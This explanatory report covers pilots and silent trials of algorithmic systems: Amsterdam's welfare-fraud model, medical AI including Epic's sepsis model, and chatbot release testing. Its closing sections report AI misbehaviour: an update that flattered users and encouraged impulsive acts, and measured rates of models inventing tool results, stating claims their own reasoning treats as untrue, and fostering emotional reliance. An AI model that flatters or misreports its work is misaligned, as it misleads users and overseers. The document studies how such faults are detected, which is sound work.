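The city chose to measure fairness by the false positive share, which is the share of all members of a group whom the system wrongly flags. Officials reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that every group should bear equally. They rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because they thought it reflected the model's efficiency more than the harm to vulnerable groups. The city could also calculate the false positive share from the re-examined flags alone.

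By this measure the model treated foreign nationals worse. According to Lighthouse Reports, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality, and men were wrongly flagged 14% more often than women. The city compared these results with those of its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

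Lighthouse Reports also gives four measures for the original model, by citizenship. The last two rows below follow from them by arithmetic.

| Original model | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Selection rate | 53.0% | 34.6% | 1.53 |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | 1.70 |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% | 0.84 |
| Base rate (calculated) | 60% | 47% | 1.27 |
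| True positive rate (calculated) | 59% | 44% | 1.33 |

These figures probably describe past investigations held back for testing, since base rates of 60% and 47% are far too high for ordinary applications. The ratio of the false positive shares, 1.29, is close to the 30% excess reported for the pre-pilot, so the two may come from the same records. If they do, there was less evidence about live applications before the pilot than there appears to be.

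The size of the bias depends heavily on the measure. Wrong flags were 29% more common among all non-Dutch applicants than among Dutch applicants. Among people whose applications did not need investigating, those without Dutch citizenship were 70% more likely to be flagged. The second gap is larger because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had sound applications, so their wrong flags were concentrated on fewer people. The false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that were wrong, was instead higher for Dutch applicants.

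Meeting the city's target would therefore not have equalised the risk of being wrongly flagged among people who had done nothing wrong. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group in these records, the false positive rate would have been 37% for non-Dutch people and 28% for Dutch people. The conflict should be much smaller on live applications. If only about 7% of those are worth investigating, nearly everyone in both groups has a sound application, so the false positive share and the false positive rate are almost equal.

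### How reweighting reduced the gap

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so it used reweighting, which makes some training records count more than others. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, the team gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the cases labelled not worth investigating.

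Invented numbers show the mechanism. Suppose the records contain 100 people of each kind, and 45 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western cases were worth investigating. A common version of the technique chooses weights that make this share equal in both groups, here 52.5%:

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Western, worth investigating | 45 | 1.17 | 52.5 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 55 | 0.86 | 47.5 |
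| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.88 | 52.5 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.19 | 47.5 |

The team then retrains the model on the weighted records. Suppose people with a non-Western nationality tend to have more registered addresses. In the original records, having many addresses is correlated with the "worth investigating" label partly because it is also correlated with nationality. In the weighted records, nationality and the label are unrelated, so that part of the correlation disappears and the model adds fewer points for extra addresses. The developers need nationality data to set the weights, but the finished model still does not use it to score people.

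After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share in the data available before the pilot. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city announced in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Other gaps remained or grew. The team had corrected only for nationality, and men still had more wrong flags than women. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially, which makes sense because flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often and the correction moved flags towards them. Full-time parents had a higher false positive rate than other applicants from the start, and this gap grew too. The city had not checked parents, and the journalists found the gap later.

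A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. But reweighting gave the model no new information about applicants, so it mostly moved errors from one group to another.

### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total, through the reweighted model, and the model's flags now led to real investigations. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the City of Amsterdam gives April to August on its research website.

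Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals had a substantially higher false positive share than foreigners. The 22% is most naturally read as a ratio of false positive shares too, since that was the city's measure. Both gaps had reversed since the original model's tests:

| | More wrong flags by nationality | More wrong flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
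| Original model, before the pilot | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

The system also failed at its main task. It sent more people to be investigated, when the city had wanted fewer, and Lighthouse Reports found that its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to pick out an application worth investigating. The threshold for flagging an application was probably too low. The model made many more wrong flags relative to missed cases than before, as one would expect after training on records where more than half of the cases were worth investigating. Raising the threshold would have been easy and would have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have closed the gaps between groups.

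The City of Amsterdam describes the outcome more favourably. Its summary of the final evaluation says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both accounts could be true if the city meant wrong flags as a share of all flags. For example, if investigations rose from 100 to 140 and needless ones from 50 to 66, the share of flags that were wrong would fall from 50% to 47%. But 16 more people would be investigated needlessly, which would be a worse result by the measure the city itself had chosen.

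A direct comparison with caseworkers might have resolved the question, but the pilot did not allow one because the model had fully replaced their first screening. Enforcement staff checked the model's flags, but the city could not see whom caseworkers would have flagged among the same applicants. It could compare the model only with the caseworkers' record from an earlier period.

### Why did the gaps reverse?

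Chance may account for part of the 22% gap. Lighthouse Reports gives percentages for the pilot but not the number of people in each group, so a proper confidence interval can't be calculated. The total of nearly 1,600 applications does allow a rough estimate. Suppose there were 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. An excess of 22% would then mean 98 women wrongly flagged against 80 men, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from 0.92 to 1.61, which includes 1, or no difference. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the numbers would be 195 and 160, and the interval would be 1.01 to 1.47. On these assumptions, a gap of this size would be barely distinguishable from chance, which fits the city's description of its bias analysis as inconclusive.

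Overcorrection explains less of the nationality gap than one might expect, given that reweighting was meant to shift wrong flags away from foreigners. On the earlier data, the reweighted model evened out wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants without overshooting. The city had not reweighted the records by sex, and men still had more wrong flags than women after the correction, yet in the pilot women had more. Something other than the weights must have changed between the two sets of results, even if it was only chance variation.

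The pilot's applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. The pre-pilot applications came from eleven months of the coronavirus pandemic, and the pilot's from a few months in 2023. If the 2023 applicants had different assets, housing or benefit histories, the same curves would have produced a different pattern of flags. The reweighting was tuned to the older records, and the pilot was apparently its first test on applications not used in that process. The city returned results to Lighthouse Reports for both the original and reweighted models on the training, pre-pilot and pilot data. If the original model's pattern of flags also reversed on the pilot's applications, that would suggest the applicants or the labels caused the reversal, rather than the reweighting. Even this comparison would be incomplete, because staff in the pilot had no particular reason to investigate an application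 that only the original model would have flagged.

The labels are harder to rule out as an explanation for the reversal. A flag counts as wrong when an investigator judges that the selected application did not need further investigation. If investigators cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily than men and foreigners, women and Dutch nationals would appear to have more wrong flags however the applications were selected. The pilot's pattern matches the one the city found in its caseworkers' decisions, which suggests this may have happened. But investigators also judged the flags in the pre-pilot, where the pattern was the opposite, so labels could explain the reversal only if staff judged applications differently when their decisions had consequences. That is possible, and checking it would require several investigators to assess the same files independently.

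More than one of these explanations could be true. Lighthouse Reports does not settle on one, and calls the reversed bias less straightforward than the problem with the threshold. Small numbers are the best-supported explanation for such uncertain results, but the evidence doesn't show that the reversal was only noise.

### An audit in which the city ran the code

European data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists its records of individual applicants. Instead, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists sent their code and tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. The newsroom believes this arrangement was the first of its kind. The totals let the journalists calculate measures that the city had not chosen and examine groups, such as parents, that it had not considered.

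Lighthouse Reports had to trust the city not to return wrong or even invented numbers, because it could not check them against the underlying records. It saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports. But those reports also came from the city, so the agreement is only modest evidence that the numbers were right.

Record-keeping also caused problems. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were substantively the same. The audit is therefore better evidence for the direction of the large gaps than for their exact size.

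Totals for one characteristic at a time also don't show how a model treats people with a combination of characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about this before the pilot. He argued that a model that treats migrants as a whole fairly may still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. The journalists received separate totals for sex, citizenship, age and parenthood, which cannot show whether this happened in the pilot.

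### The decision to stop

The strongest opposition had come well before the pilot, from the Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It said that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing so much personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to the lack of democratic control and to features such as year of birth, which it considered discriminatory.

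In response, the city removed age and some other features but continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the council would probably never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Yet much of the council's case did not depend on the test results, because even a model with no measurable bias would still have processed every applicant's data to find a small number of fraudulent claims.

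City council members first heard about the project in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote, and she later asked what else the money could have paid for. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, which had reviewed and approved the model.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. He later told the council that he could hardly have justified continuing after a pilot that showed "enormous bias". De Koning said more cautiously that the city could not "definitely" show that the system was not discriminating, and he would have liked about 12 more months to test and improve it. The City of Amsterdam's official reason is close to de Koning's view, namely that the project could not meet the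 condition of preventing unintended discrimination "with certainty". No pilot of 1,600 applications could have met that condition, because even identical results for every group would not have ruled out a real difference too small to detect.

The pilot succeeded as a safeguard against full adoption. Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission had all approved Smart Check, and it had done well in the last tests before the pilot. A few months of live use revealed the excess investigations and the new gaps, so the city stopped the system before it became the routine screen for new welfare applications.

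The pilot provided this protection, but it also put some applicants through needless investigations. Some of that harm was avoidable. A silent trial of the reweighted model on new applications would have shown how many people it would flag and from which groups. Investigators could then have re-examined a sample of the files, as they had in the pre-pilot.

The pilot did less to protect applicants from caseworkers' bias. When Smart Check ended, the city went back to the old method, which, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. For this reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the reporters that stopping was "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process discriminates and said the council had always pointed this out, but she did not see it as an argument for the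 algorithm. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city promised a study of human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

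## How should a pilot be designed to expose unfair effects?

Amsterdam's pilot stopped a faulty system, but the city could not tell whether the model, the applicants or the investigators' judgements had caused the new gaps between groups, partly because it had no comparison group. A design that can separate these causes starts with a silent trial. Before the first live case, the organisation chooses its stopping rules and how it will measure differences between groups. It then randomly assigns live cases to the new system or the old process, and extends the system in steps. Reviewers judge cases without seeing the scores and also check a sample of unflagged cases.

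### Starting with a silent trial

Before a silent trial begins, staff stop changing the system. Running it unseen on live data exposes technical faults that tests on old records can hide. One is data leakage, where old records contain information that nobody would have when making a real decision. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) describes a model for choosing which tenants facing eviction in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, should receive help with rent. An early version relied heavily on whether a tenant's age was missing from the records and had been estimated. Social services filled in the age when a person later used them, so the old records revealed later events. The developers found this fault themselves, but a silent trial would also have exposed it, because live data can't include later updates.

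In September 2022 the county's model listed 100 tenants at risk, while staff continued to distribute help in the usual way. Over the next year 22 of the tenants used homelessness services, close to the 20% found in tests on old records. Only 12 of the 100 received rental assistance, and 17 became homeless without requesting or receiving it. The trial therefore confirmed the model's accuracy and showed whom the existing process missed.

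A model can also do badly in a silent trial. In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues describe a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-back images and 0.50 in a silent trial, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right side, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the AUC to about 0.85. After retraining, the model scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial.

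Kwong and colleagues then compared groups and found that the model caught more than 90% of obstructions in each group for which they could calculate a rate. It caught all six obstructed kidneys in girls, but even if those were independent cases, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as 39%. A silent trial may need to run much longer to compare groups than to reveal a broken image format.

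### What silent trials in hospitals have measured

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, identified 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. These came from 16 countries, according to *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology. Most of the papers reported technical measures such as AUC and the share of flags that were right. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians at the site had established about the same patients, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The papers also included less discussion of how staff would use the outputs or what patients and other affected people thought.

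The common measures listed in the review's abstract do not include comparisons between groups. This fits *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), which names local fairness assessment as a neglected use of silent trials. The article introduces CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international group that is writing guidance for hospitals. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines for silent trials existed in February 2026, and that McCradden, who leads the project, wants the trials to become mandatory.

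CANAIRI argues for local trials because a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another. A hospital that runs its own trial can set thresholds for its own patients, find out whether its data reach the model in time, and compare the groups it treats. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard", based on her experience at a Toronto children's hospital. The group also wants trials to cover legal, economic and human factors, and calls these broader trials "translational trials".

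The case for local trials is strong for finding technical failures but weaker for finding unfair effects, because a small hospital may treat too few patients from a minority group to learn anything about them. If the law required silent trials, hospitals could produce many reports of "no difference found" that mean very little, unless they used the same measures and pooled their results.

### The Epic sepsis model

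In 2018 the medical records company Epic Systems released a model to warn of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and about 12% of its alerts were correct.

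Much of the difference came from how sepsis was labeled. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

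Epic disputed the 2021 findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital would do first. It said their low threshold suited a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who might otherwise have been missed.

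Epic was right that hospitals need to choose their own thresholds. But changing the threshold could not have raised the AUC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on it, and with a higher threshold the model would have missed more than 67% of cases. Flagging the 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics is a potential benefit, though there was only one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert. These patients made up 7% of all sepsis cases. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026), Fosset, Pensier and colleagues mistakenly give 7% as the share of sepsis cases that the model identified, which was 33%. They also blame drift, but the Michigan study compared a hospital's results with the developer's and did not measure change over time.

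Michigan was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies of the model and finds an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A hospital therefore could not have worked out its own result from the developer's average.

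In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version at every site and broadly in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With thresholds set this way, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct, depending on the site. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

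Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed each group's sepsis rate. They compared typical scores and AUC for each group, which is useful but doesn't show how many false alarms each group would get at a hospital's chosen threshold. The study counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had received cultures and antibiotics. Because staff could see the alerts, an alert could have prompted the orders that made it count as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests this effect was not large. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

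A silent trial of the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston avoided this problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, recorded scores during 198,494 visits in 2024 without showing them to clinicians. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactic acid test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis, the overall AUC under that definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Part of the apparent accuracy therefore came from patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

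### Adding a live comparison

Suppose the benefits office has completed a silent trial and now starts a live pilot with 8,000 applications, half from group A and half from group B. Within each group, it randomly assigns applications to the old process, in which caseworkers choose whom to investigate, or the new one, in which the system chooses. The two sets of applicants should then be similar, and a change in the law or the economy during the pilot would affect both. If the office instead compared the new process with last year's caseworkers, it could mistake the effect of such a change for an effect of the system.

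Another reason to keep a comparison group is that when a warning leads staff to prevent the predicted harm, the warning looks wrong in the records. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* that a model can therefore appear to get worse while working as well as before. Comparing what happens to people under the two processes avoids this problem.

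Randomly assigning individual applications works badly if the same caseworkers handle both processes and start to imitate the system's choices. The office can assign whole teams or branches instead, though it will need many of them, because applicants at one branch tend to resemble each other. Randomisation is also harder to justify when the system distributes help. In Allegheny County, a randomised trial would have withheld rent money from eligible people who would otherwise have received it. The developers considered using people who happened to call the helpline when the waiting list was full or the money had run out as a comparison group. That would avoid turning anyone away for the sake of the study, but it could mislead if, for example, the money usually ran out at the end of the month and people who called then were in greater need.

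Reviewers must also decide which flags were right. A reviewer who sees a high score may search a file until they find a problem, which makes the system look more accurate than it is. If group B tends to get higher scores, its files also get more of this scrutiny. The office therefore gives reviewers a mixture of files from both processes, with the scores and the reasons for selection removed. A second reviewer can independently judge some of the same files to show how much the labels depend on the reviewer.

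The mixture includes one in five of the applications that nobody flagged, chosen at random. Without this check the office would learn nothing about missed errors. The invented results are:

| | Old process, group A | Old process, group B | New process, group A | New process, group B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Applications | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged | 240 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Right flags | 100 | 100 | 140 | 60 |
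| Wrong flags | 140 | 100 | 60 | 140 |
| False positive share | 7% | 5% | 3% | 7% |
| Unflagged applications checked | 352 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Errors found in the check | 20 | 20 | 12 | 28 |
| Estimated errors missed | 100 | 100 | 60 | 140 |
| Estimated share of errors caught | 50% | 50% | 70% | 30% |

The new process has better totals than the caseworkers but leaves group B worse off. It finds 200 errors, as many as the caseworkers do, with 200 wrong flags instead of 240. It also flags 10% of each group, so the silent trial would have shown an impact ratio of 1.00. But group B's false positive share is 7%, up from 5% with caseworkers. The system also seems to miss more of group B's errors, which can hurt applicants if the office later reclaims the overpayments.

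The increase in wrong flags is unlikely to be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The evidence on missed errors is weaker. The check found 28 errors in group B under the new process and 20 under the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the office should check more files before relying on it.

### Stopping rules and gradual expansion

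An official who wanted to keep this system could truthfully report fewer wrong flags and equal selection rates. To prevent officials from choosing measures after seeing the results, the office should write down its measures, the groups it will compare and the dates on which it will review the results before the pilot starts. It could decide, for instance, to pause the new process if either group's false positive share is more than one percentage point above its share under the old process and the confidence interval for the increase excludes zero. The system in this example meets both conditions. Because the rule compares each group's share with its own share under the old process, the office can't satisfy it by treating group A worse. An office more worried about harm than about stopping needlessly could drop the confidence interval condition, and it should pause at once after a serious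 individual harm, such as an eviction caused by a delayed payment.

A project can continue after a pause. Fosset and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model that becomes unreliable for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital turns off alerts for those patients, finds the cause, adjusts the model and runs it silently for seven days before restoring the alerts. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which staff return to an earlier version if the silent test doesn't resolve the problem. Seven days may be enough to confirm that the software runs properly, but not that a gap between groups has closed.

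Expanding a pilot in steps limits how many people a fault can reach. It also shows whether results from one district hold in the next, where the applicants or staff may be different. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends deciding explicitly at each stage whether to expand, revise or stop, based on evidence specified beforehand. A public body can run the expansion as a stepped-wedge trial, in which branches switch to the new system in random order and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. More branches use the system as time passes, so the analysis has to separate its effects from other changes over the same period. The design also assumes that every branch will eventually adopt the system, which may make officials reluctant to stop.

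### Putting people at risk to learn about a system

A silent trial exposes applicants to much less risk than a live pilot. But because nobody acts on the model's outputs, it can't show how caseworkers and applicants would react to flags, or whether people would end up better off. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a way to study a model's behaviour safely before a randomised trial measures its effect on patients.

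The objection to live pilots is still serious. In the example, the new process wrongly flags 40 more people in group B than the old one, and they are harmed by an experiment that mainly benefits later applicants. The old process also harms people, with 240 wrong flags, and refusing to experiment wouldn't prevent those. That existing harm justifies a pilot only if the office doesn't already know which process is better and has removed every fault it could have found in a silent trial.

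Medical trials usually ask participants for consent. Nichol (2026) reports that an expert panel on trials of autonomous medical AI listed informed consent and comparison with existing care among the main ethical considerations. Consent is less convincing at a benefits office, because people who need money for rent may not feel free to refuse. The office can tell applicants about the pilot and let them choose the old process without penalty or delay. If people in group B refuse the pilot much more often than others, those who stay in it will no longer represent their group, so the office should record and report refusals by group.

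Appeals protect people who did not refuse. They work best if the person who hears the appeal has not seen the score and if payments continue during the investigation, since an appeal that takes six months is little help to someone who can't pay this month's rent. The office can't use appeals to measure fairness, because people with less time or less confidence in officials may not appeal even when the decision was wrong.

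The office could also compensate everyone whom the new process wrongly flags, without requiring them to prove a loss. Paying €100 to each of the 200 people in the example would cost €20,000, much less than Amsterdam's project cost. A fixed payment would make up for a lost day's work better than for the distress of an unannounced home visit, so the office should also exclude its most intrusive methods from the pilot. None of these protections would address the Amsterdam Participation Council's objection to processing every applicant's data, so an office has to decide whether that processing is acceptable before a pilot.

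## How are unexpected chatbot behaviours found before and after release?

A chatbot developer can set up a pilot with a comparison group far more easily than a benefits office can. In what software companies call an A/B test, the developer gives some users a new version of the model, leaves the others on the old one and compares how the two groups respond. In April 2025 OpenAI ran an A/B test on an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Users liked the new version, so OpenAI released it to everyone. Three days later the company began to withdraw it because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

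### The GPT-4o update

Developers refine a chatbot with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's signals cover, among other things, whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

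The update generally did well in tests on prepared prompts and also did well in the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH did best with trial users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

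OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each new model before release, and some said this one felt slightly off. The company had no formal test for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), although its guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH validated users too readily and opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI released the model because it gave favourable numbers more weight than a few people's impressions.

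The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Complaints started immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to reverse the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

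The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them. If the A/B test compared HH with that version, as seems likely, even a direct measure of flattery would have shown only how much worse HH was than a model that was already too flattering.

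### Why the trial could not detect flattery

People give a thumbs-up to replies that flatter them as well as to replies that help them, so a rise in ratings doesn't show which kind has become more common. OpenAI had also used the same sort of rating to train the model, which made the problem worse. If flattery earned extra approval during training, it would do so in the trial too, so the trial was not an independent check. Enrolling more users would not have solved this, because it would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked HH.

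*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real past conflict from their own lives in a live chat. Some talked to a model adjusted to affirm what users had done, and the others to a model that did not. Those with the affirming model rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and about 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated the affirming model 9% higher on quality. A developer who compared the two models by ratings and return visits would have chosen the affirming one.

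The people in the live chats may sometimes have been right about their conflicts. In two companion experiments, 1,605 people instead imagined being someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Affirming replies raised their sense of being right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, so their extra confidence was misplaced, at least by the forum's judgment.

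To detect flattery, a developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased. Cheng and colleagues built one from 2,000 forum posts in which readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. They gave the posts to 11 leading models, which affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. Forum readers are not a neutral authority on morals, so 51% is not a precise error rate. But a developer can use the same posts to check before release whether a new version affirms posters' actions more often than the old one. This kind of test was feasible well before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

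After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release if testers' impressions suggest behaviour problems, even when the A/B results look good. The new tests should catch another flattering model, but they will not catch a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

### Replaying past conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which looks for unknown faults as well as known ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes it in detail. The method resembles a silent trial but uses old requests, so the developer can finish the simulation before release.

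The researchers first draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after the sampled message, and the unreleased model writes a new reply. An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list, and they add any important ones it finds.

For every fault on the list, the researchers write instructions for a grading model on what to count, then keep them fixed. The share of simulated replies that the grader marks is the forecast of how often the fault will occur after release. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts. If they changed the instructions in between, they could not tell a change in the model from a change in the grading.

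Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates may not hold for them.

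The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the only ones the team made without knowing the outcome. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts are a fair test of the method's accuracy, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide whether to release the model.

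GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real replies, so none of these comparisons would reveal a fault that it consistently overlooks. That fault would be missing from both the forecast and the outcome, and the forecast would look accurate.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's existing test uses difficult prompts, which are real messages selected because earlier models had answered them badly. Williams and colleagues compared this test with deployment simulation on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

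Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremist content. Neither the old nor the new model produced any in those tests, so the prompts showed no change even though the rate in real use changed. This is a defect, because a test that every model passes can't detect an improvement or a decline. Without the extremism cases, though, simulation's lead would be much smaller, with nine out of ten correct against seven out of ten for the difficult prompts. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, simulation got 8 directions right and the difficult prompts got 9.

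The forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is the median error given in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a fault really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7. This may be good enough for many decisions. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts did no better on average than simply assuming that every rate would stay where it had been with GPT-5.2. Some of the rates per 100,000 replies show why:

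| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
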